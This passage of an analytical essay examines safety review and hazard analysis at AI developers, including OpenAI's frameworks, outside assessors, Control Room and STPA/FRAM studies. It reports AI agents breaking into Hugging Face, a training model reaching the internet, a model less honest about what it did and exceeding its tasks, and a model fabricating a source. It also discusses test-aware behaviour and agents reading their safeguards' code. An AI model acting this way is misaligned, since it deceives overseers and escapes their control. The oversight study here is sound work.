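The results were much less dramatic when the Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. Complications barely changed, and the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

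Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so other changes could have affected either result. The eight hospitals had volunteered, received help with introducing the checklist and knew that researchers were watching. Several were in poorer countries, where surgery was more dangerous and simple checks could prevent more harm. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but staff can tick every box without listening to each other. The Ontario study also can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, since its margin of error included a reduction in deaths of about a fifth.

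The surgical checklist is the only one of these practices whose adoption was followed by a large measured fall in deaths, and the fall did not recur when a whole province adopted it. In the eight hospitals where deaths fell, nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from people speaking up and how much from items such as giving antibiotics on time. For crew resource management (CRM), there is good evidence that trainees like it, reasonable evidence that many behave differently afterward, and conflicting evidence on accidents. The evidence for psychological safety and inclusive leaders comes mainly from surveys. Support for stop-work authority, written dissent and protected reporting comes mainly from histories of where they worked or failed.

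These practices are still worth adopting before better evidence arrives, since most are cheap and serious accidents are too rare for a single company to learn much from its own accident rate. A company can instead measure whether people speak up. The NTSB's proposal for the simulator would work in other settings: a senior person makes a deliberate mistake in an exercise, and observers count how many people notice it and how many of those object. These counts would also show whether people who stayed silent had missed the mistake or had noticed it and not objected, which the NTSB could not determine in the 37 accidents it studied.

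## Who reviews safety at AI developers now?

At the largest AI developers, executives decide whether to release a model, usually on the advice of their own staff. OpenAI changed how it reviews safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It now wants senior staff to approve the safety evidence before each major training run, and in November it agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its internal models.

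### Releases at OpenAI

A model's capabilities determine how much scrutiny it gets. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development.

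At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several functions, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management then decides and can reject the advice. The Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Outsiders know little about the advisory group. The framework does not name its members, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and that its leaders served one-year terms. Some staff knew little more, and a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised." More is known about the board's committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since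 September 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has left the committee, whereas an airline's safety review board includes the executive who may most want the new route.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. It also says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. This approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, unlike the Challenger launch decision, in which the engineers who opposed launching had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

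OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, its most capable model at the time. On August 7 the company determined that Astra might have Critical hacking skills and extended its monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI did not announce that Astra had met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Waiting for proof would have delayed the extra monitoring by more than three weeks.

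However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a large gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a broader rule under which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from sealed-off research to practical use by employees, and another before the public can use it. This would catch a dangerous model earlier. But OpenAI says only that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how often the group will see them.

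The number of people who do the underlying work is also unclear. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The advisory group depends on such staff because leaders with other jobs are unlikely to run their own tests. NASA's safety staff had the same difficulty before the Columbia accident.

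### Other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force at the end of 2025, left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need approval from either. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

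Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework relied on internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve a plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance, and Meta gave it to a leadership team. In each case, the decision-makers worked for the company that built the model.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025. The table below covers six of them.

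| Developer | Dangers covered | Conditions for halting a release? | Conditions for halting development? | Sets timing of evaluations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, models that act against their developers' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
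| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | The same weapons as Anthropic, hacking, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | No | No |

Developers can cause harm before any release, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, so conditions for halting development matter. xAI's policy was the weakest of the six on this point. It relied more than most on benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score. A numerical limit is harder to dispute than an expert's judgement, but it's much less useful if the policy doesn't specify when staff must measure the model against it.

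A "yes" in the table means only that the policy contains such a condition. Meta's condition, for example, applies if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce, but someone at Meta must still judge whether a safeguard has reduced the risk.

### How developers look for hazards

Most developers start with threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's capabilities to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and lists scenarios that could lead to it. One such outcome is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups of these people learn to do the necessary laboratory work reliably.

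Meta's approach resembles a fault tree and has the same weakness, because the team will not investigate an outcome that nobody thought to list. In December 2025, Meta's list of outcomes did not include a model escaping its developer's control. In August 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

OpenAI draws on its own research and on advice from academics, independent specialists, industry groups and governments. It then runs evaluations for the dangers on its list and uses red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. Better techniques may later draw more out of the same model, so OpenAI treats a single round of results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

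The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but does not specify them. It doesn't mention HAZOP, FMEA or STPA, and neither do the passages on thresholds and threat models that *Common Elements* quotes from the other five developers. The framework does cite ISO 42001 and a US government framework for managing AI risk, but these are general management guides.

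An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI considered a danger and dismissed it or never considered it, just as with a HAZOP record that lists only the problems.

In May, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's framework listed the general danger. It defined loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". But a list of categories does not show staff how a particular test could go wrong.

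### A safety case before each training run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

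The proposal covers three layers of protection. The first is alignment, which means training the model to act as its developers intend. Staff would check the training tasks for flaws that let a model score highly by cheating, and watch for models that behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. The second is containment, which includes the sealed-off environment where the model runs and the computers that host it. The third is monitoring. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would stop automatically.

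*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the approval process. Once the safety case is complete, another colleague looks for flaws in its argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must reply to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

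Making the dissent report compulsory may help a junior author in the same way that the two-challenge rule helps a first officer, by making criticism part of the job. The author may still hold back if the training team's leader influences promotions.

OpenAI's veto resembles the one that SUBSAFE gives to three Navy offices. But two of those offices have no responsibility for cost or schedule, whereas a head of research may want the training run more than anyone else. The veto's value therefore depends mainly on the head of safety and the chief scientist, who also work for OpenAI.

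OpenAI also plans to make the leader of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to consider this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also discourage them from reporting incidents, as in the hospital units that had low error counts because nurses were afraid to report mistakes. OpenAI could reduce this risk by rewarding leaders when their teams find and report incidents early.

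The two processes differ on most of the choices that gave older review boards their power.

| Choice | Release of a model | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A planned release, with more scrutiny above a capability threshold | Starting or continuing the run |
| Who takes part? | The Safety Advisory Group, top management and the board's committee | Senior leaders, including those for research, safety and science |
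| Do reviewers advise or decide? | The group advises and management decides | Each leader can veto the run |
| Who can check or overrule them? | The board | The board's committee can read the safety case, and auditors can check its evidence |
| What happens to dissent? | The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate procedure | A colleague writes a dissent report and the training team must answer it |
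| Does it cover internal work? | Some internal use | Yes |
| What does OpenAI publish? | Its assessment of the model's risks | The findings of investigations into serious incidents |

AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully carrying out the proposal would be a great improvement, but would not be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that this power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, much as airlines learn from near misses.

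#### What has OpenAI put into practice?

OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them. In August, it had already adopted a similar rule for alerts. When its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

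In November the company announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number, and the computers that run the model check it with Control Room before producing any output. If a monitor asks for the job to stop, Control Room rejects the job's further requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job. Every research job in which a model works as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case.

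If the software works as intended, a researcher who skips the review should therefore be unable to run the job. NASA's managers, by contrast, could waive a launch constraint and fly anyway. But the software can check only that a safety case has approval, and someone still has to read it. If staff produce hundreds of cases a week, they may start copying the last one and treating the work as a formality, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

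OpenAI has shown that it will stop work, at least temporarily. After a model in training used a flaw in the company's network settings to reach the internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. About a week after the incident, it shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its task without permission.

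The shelved release is weaker evidence than the halt in training. A model that misleads users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and only the safety reviewers opposed.

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety-case programme, and two other safety researchers around the time it published the proposal, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In a reply quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns.

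OpenAI's safety and alignment leaders also decide whether to investigate incidents further after researchers report them, under a disclosure policy announced on September 16. The policy covers cases in which a model has acted against the company's intentions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes six cases that OpenAI revealed with the policy. In one, which happened in October 2025 and became public eleven months later, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite that file as its source.

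### When every department approves

Having more people approve a decision does not always make it safer. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies.

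Reuters could not establish from the approvals alone what each reviewer had checked. Lawyers may have checked whether a rule was legal and engineers whether a chatbot could follow it, and each department may have assumed that another had asked whether the rule was right. Some reviewers may never have read the passage because the document was so long, though a parent who read that page would probably have objected at once.

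Meta's safety framework covers only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, so the case is not a failure of that framework. The case is still relevant to OpenAI's proposal, because a research chief, a head of safety and a chief scientist could also share an assumption that an outsider would question.

### Four outside assessors

Outside evaluators have examined unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which of that information METR could publish.

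An embedded assessor has continuing access to a developer's internal models, systems or staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept such assessors and give them the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16 for a first phase, which it also links to its commitments under the White House Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that give each assessor a different task.

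| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
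| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its work and monitoring records | One training run. OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

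Apollo's task shows how an assessor can test a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If the last claim is false, the evidence for the third is much weaker, because OpenAI's monitors could have missed an attempt.

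Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

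#### Is this the access of an employee?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

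An assessor with access to models and records can find out what a model did but may not learn what staff knew about it. An assessor who could read internal messages might have found the warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face attack. An employee worried about a manager is also unlikely to approach an assessor who must then inform the company.

The three dismissed researchers, who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the attack, object that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but considers the agreements reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents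 and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

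Some limits on assessors' access are reasonable, because Slack messages contain personal information and commercial secrets, and a leaked model could itself be dangerous. But instead of excluding Slack altogether, OpenAI could let assessors visit its premises to read messages about particular incidents, and forbid them to make copies.

The assessors' usefulness also depends on what they are asked to judge. None of the first four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what SUBSAFE's auditors do for the Navy. Transluce's planned second assessment, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

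## Can structured hazard identification be applied to AI systems?

Researchers have tried structured hazard identification on AI systems for about a decade. It has worked better on questions about the organisation around a model, such as who can shut it down and who hears about an alarm, than on the model itself. OpenAI's current framework names none of the established methods, although a team there published a hazard analysis of one of the company's models in 2022.

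### The first attempts

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, analysed Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code from instructions in ordinary language. A hazard analysis normally starts from knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails. The team knew only some of this about Codex, so they tested it first. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it wrote poor code for programs that run several processes at once.

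The team then looked for hazards in the product's design, uses, economic effects and other areas. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Three of their published examples follow.

| Hazard | Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | 3E |
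| Codex writes code that treats some groups of people unfairly | 2B | 2C |
| A programmer's code contains a bug and Codex adds more | 2B | 2C |

Under the team's rules, a 2B hazard required stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. A 2C hazard needed a decision from upper management, and a 1E or 3E hazard needed only a management review. The team acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far each safeguard would lower a rating, so the ratings in the last column are untested estimates.

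The team rated the weapons hazard improbable because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. They called for continual testing in case the model improved. If improvement had raised the probability rating by one step, the decision would have gone to upper management, and a rise of three steps would have put the hazard well inside the range for stopping operations. An analyst who applied the original rating to a later model without repeating the tests could have been badly wrong. Four years later, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws while breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

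In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods that developers could borrow. They found more than 100 techniques, mostly from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for use against catastrophic risks from AI. They strongly recommended three simple ones: classifying known risks, collecting expert forecasts, and plotting risks on a grid of likelihood and severity. They recommended bow-tie diagrams but only "encouraged" STPA, because it takes a long time to learn and experts disagree about whether it finds more hazards than older methods or just different ones.

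HAZOP and FMEA are not among the ten, although Koessler and Schuett cite researchers who had adapted HAZOP to AI by 2015 and FMEA by 2020. They excluded many techniques designed for hardware. They also excluded those for making routine human work more reliable, because they saw no routine task at an AI developer that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They advised developers to reconsider if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems, which employees now do. For example, on-call staff at OpenAI were overseeing such a system in June 2026 when they advised against stopping a test run, shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

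Two of their other suggestions would have been useful that summer. They proposed that developers draw up emergency plans for events such as a model escaping onto the internet, and that staff look, before a test, for moments when nobody is checking what the model is doing.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, such as discrimination. After an introduction to FMEA and STPA, the participants strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure, but they doubted that their employers would use them.

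They also saw technical problems. One participant said it was very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires. Another pointed out that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries, so an FMEA team would struggle to decide what belongs in each row. Several questioned how either method would work for a model with no defined use or with many uses.

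Other doubts were about the companies. Managers judged product teams by what they launched, and some ethics reviews were optional. One product manager thought a company would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and dramatically change its incentives before engineers would do this work themselves. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA was useful before they tried it.

These were first impressions, and nobody in the study applied either method to a real system. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. Mylius reports that Rismani and two other researchers went further in 2024, with case studies that applied STPA to narrow AI systems. But a narrow system does one job, so its designers can state its purpose.

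Mylius argued in 2025 for using a structured method on frontier models too. Developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. A reviewer could therefore check whether a developer had dealt with every hazard on its list, but not how thoroughly the developer had searched for hazards. With an STPA, the reviewer can trace each safeguard to a particular command and loss, and can see which commands nobody examined. If the system changes, staff can also find the parts of the safety case that need revising.

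Mylius does not claim that STPA is the only method with these advantages, and he wants developers to publish whichever method they use. A fixed method makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list, as the two hospital teams that used FMEA showed.

### Three methods and an imaginary developer

In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues published a much more detailed analysis of an imaginary developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on real developers' safety frameworks and reports, and on current laws and research. They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitors, human review of the agent's code, and limits on what the agent could run. They were especially concerned that people might lose control of the company's own code and computers.

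One of the three methods was systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which analysts use to check a plan before they know the details of the system. They write down who is supposed to control what and how each controller finds out whether a command worked, then look for anything missing.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Developers had published a fair amount about their monitors and access controls, but much less about who writes and updates the rules behind them. Four tasks had no named owner: maintaining the rules on what the agent can access, assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that staff no longer trust, and reporting incidents to the regulator.

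The analysis also found that a senior safety officer can temporarily widen a model's internal use, by allowing it before a full audit is complete, but that nobody has a matching power to narrow it again. This finding is weakened by the researchers' own table, in which the same officer can restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up a model. The clearer gap is that no named person has the job of pausing a model already in use. The table also lists no source of information for either of the officer's decisions.

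A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards promised clearer rules on who can stop a test run. This is better evidence for structured methods than Google's STPA pilot, because Carlucci and colleagues described the gap before the attack. But they listed about 50 gaps, and a list that long would probably include at least one match for almost any incident.

For their STPA, the researchers mapped the commands that engineers, a safety team and the AI agent could give. They used a language model to suggest about 250 ways these commands could go wrong, then merged them into 35 general scenarios. Many of these involve delay. If the agent works for several hours without a break, and a person reviews a suspicious session half an hour after it ends, the safety team can correctly order the agent to stop but do so too late. In another scenario, someone shuts the agent down,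 but other programs it started keep running.

The third method was the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts look for harm that can build up through ordinary variation in how people work, even if no safeguard fails outright. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave the same few reviewers to check more and more code. Each decision may be sensible, but managers make them all under pressure to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together. NASA's engineers came to accept worsening O-ring damage in a similarly gradual way.

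FRAM led the researchers to three other problems. The company might switch to a more capable model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers may start to judge its later work by the habits of its earlier work. And because the agent explains each change it proposes, a reviewer may check only that the code matches the explanation. The researchers discarded two further patterns, one because the safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was only an ordinary software quality issue.

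Carlucci and colleagues had access only to public documents, so the owners they found missing may exist inside real companies. This limits FRAM most, because its analysts are supposed to watch people at work. The results of all three methods also depend on who does the analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that a language model's suggestions may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

Another problem is that the analysis combines several developers into one company. The half-hour delay before human review comes from OpenAI's account of its monitoring, while the tasks that last for hours or days come from Anthropic's account of its own model. The resulting hazard might not exist in quite that form at either company. The analysis could also miss a real gap at one developer because another had filled it.

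### Worked example: an order to hold a release

An invented example shows how STPA could improve a developer's safety review board. The board can order a hold on the release of a model. The loss it wants to prevent is a criminal using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hazard is that someone can use a model whose hacking skill exceeds what its safeguards can handle.

The analysts first map who gives commands and who receives information. Evaluators test each model and send their results to the product team, which writes a summary for the board. The board sends its orders to a release manager, who operates the software that gives people access to models. The head of research decides when staff can start using a model internally, and the chief executive can overrule the board. The analysts then ask how an order to hold a release could be unsafe.

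| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Underlying problem | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board never orders a hold | Evaluators discover on Friday that the model can break into hospital software, but the board read the product team's summary on Wednesday | Missing feedback from the evaluators to the board | Evaluators send worrying results straight to the board. The software blocks release until the board has considered the results for that version |
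| The board orders a needless hold | An alarming score comes from a faulty test. The evaluators tell the product team but not the board | Missing feedback about the faulty test | Evaluators repeat the test within two days and report to the board, while the hold stays in place |
| The board orders a hold after internal deployment has begun | The head of research lets engineers use the model in March, and the board first hears of it in May | An executive can bypass the board | The software blocks internal use until the board approves it. Any later hold also withdraws internal access |
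| Someone lifts the hold before anyone has checked the fix | Engineers say that they have improved a classifier. The chief executive lifts the hold because a rival is about to launch | An executive can overrule the board | The hold ends only after evaluators who did not work on the fix repeat the failed test. Only the company's directors can make an exception, in writing |

A needless hold can do harm if the new model corrects a weakness in the one customers already use. The board should therefore compare the new model with the old one instead of assuming that delay is always safe. False alarms can also make people less willing to follow the next order, a scenario that Carlucci and colleagues list.

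A late hold cannot undo what the model has already done. By May, the model in the example may have written code that other parts of the company depend on. The analysts should therefore add a requirement that staff review the model's earlier work and stop any programs it left running.

Some of the requirements create new problems. If researchers produce a new version of the model every day, the board cannot review each one carefully, and its members may start approving versions without reading the results. The developer would have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review, and somebody could then avoid a review by describing a large change as a small one.

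A HAZOP team could have found several of the same problems by applying "no", "early" and "late" to the board's order. But drawing the map makes it obvious, before anyone considers a guide word, that the evaluators can reach the board only through the team that wants to launch the model. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position before the Challenger launch, and their objection never reached NASA's top managers.

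### What is different about AI?

All four requirements in the example depend on the evaluators' tests revealing what the model can do. A pump is much easier to test, because its designers know what it is supposed to do and it does not behave differently when someone is watching. Several objections to using hazard methods on AI are based on differences like these.

#### No stable design intent

HAZOP requires a statement of design intent, but nobody writes one for everything a general-purpose model might do. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP partly for this reason.

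The best reply is that developers do have clear intentions for the system around the model. "Test agents cannot contact one another" is as definite as "cold water flows whenever the feed is running". A team could apply the guide word "as well as" to the agents' output and ask what would happen if they sent one another messages in addition to giving answers. OpenAI's agents did this in July, though it is easy to choose the right guide word in hindsight.

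This reply works for hazards that involve escape, access or permissions. It helps less with harmful advice, because a customer can ask a question and receive a dangerous answer while everything around the model works as intended. The team would need to consider an enormous range of questions, and it could not use guide words to identify which ones matter.

#### Capabilities discovered after training

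Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested Codex before analysing its hazards. That is sensible for a release, but a model that can act during training may cause harm before anyone has tested it.

Analysts can instead assume that a model has a capability before they know whether it does. Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks before training as well as before release, and suggest using STPA to check whether a developer could keep control of a model more capable than any before it. For example, analysts could assume that the model can find unknown software flaws, then ask which safeguards would still work.

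But the team has to decide how much capability to assume. If it assumes the model can defeat every safeguard, the only remaining option is not to train it. If it assumes too little, it may repeat the mistake of treating a current weakness as permanent. STPA doesn't specify how much to assume, so analysts still need tests and forecasts.

#### Models that behave differently under test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and the board would then learn very little from a good result. FRAM is poorly suited to this problem because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, its users assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, not trying to defeat the safeguards.

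STPA handles unreliable test results better, because analysts already consider what happens when a controller receives false information. They can treat a test result as a sensor reading that may be wrong, and identify every decision that depends on it. In the worked example, the board could require a safeguard that would contain the model even if the test were wrong.

Unlike a stuck thermometer, however, an AI system may adapt when engineers add a safeguard. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards. A second AI system that monitors the first may share its weaknesses or cooperate with it. Analysts can use the map to identify where the developer relies on a model's honesty, but not to tell whether the model is honest. They should restrict access to the map, since someone could use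 it to find a way around the safeguards.

#### No failure history

Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a pump will stop. Researchers can make similar estimates for criminals who use AI to hack, because a standard catalogue breaks attacks into steps and there are decades of data on them. Carlucci and colleagues found nothing comparable for a loss of control over AI, with no established way to divide such an event into steps and no catastrophic case to count.

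HAZOP and STPA teams can work without failure rates, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. The break-ins of 2026 have also begun to provide a record of incidents. Anthropic has counted the intrusions in its own test runs, but the rate it found came from particular models and misconfigured tests. That rate may not apply to the next model, and it is little help in estimating the likelihood of a much larger disaster.

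The lack of data also makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because they thought estimates based on public information would look more precise than they were. A developer's staff cannot fix 50 gaps and examine 35 scenarios at once. They could rate probability with letters, as OpenAI's team did for Codex, but the ratings would still be guesses.

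#### Analyses that go out of date

A chemical plant may run for years with the same pipes, but an AI developer may replace its model within weeks. An analysis of the old model's capabilities could be wrong about the new one as soon as staff begin using it.

The company around the model usually changes more slowly. The same people may approve access, review code and stop test runs after the switch, so analysts can reuse much of their map. Mylius thinks this would make later analyses require less work, and that language models could help update them. Analysts would review the commands affected by each change instead of starting again.

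That works well if the change is a new approval form. But a much more capable model could alter the assumptions behind every command on the map, including how long a person has to respond. Using AI to speed up the analysis creates another hazard if the system under review, or a closely related one, helps to write it. Developers could reduce this risk by having people check each assumption about the new model before they use it, but then the slowest part of the work still depends on people.

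### A pilot inside a developer

Staff at a developer could test many of these replies using information that outsiders don't have. Mylius proposes a small pilot for companies without a structured method, in which one or two people would use STPA to study a single threat that already worries the company. Someone with a background in system safety could learn enough of the method within a few weeks. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published an STPA standard in March 2025.

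The analysts would interview people who know how the system works in practice, then compare the STPA results with the hazards the company had already found. If they found new hazards, staff would design safeguards and the analysts would repeat the STPA to check the safeguards. The company would also record how much time the work took and how serious the new hazards were, then decide whether to study another threat.

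This would cost little, but the proposed comparison favours STPA, because two people who spend several weeks studying a system will probably notice something their colleagues missed, whatever method they use. The company could ask another pair with similar experience to study the same threat for the same length of time without STPA. Someone who doesn't know which pair wrote which list could then judge the hazards each pair found.

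## What happens when staff at AI developers raise concerns?

Hazard analysts and safety review boards at AI developers depend on what staff are willing to tell them. Most public evidence about what happens to staff who speak up comes from cases at OpenAI. OpenAI may treat such staff worse than its rivals do, or its disputes may have become public more often.

### Exit terms and an open letter

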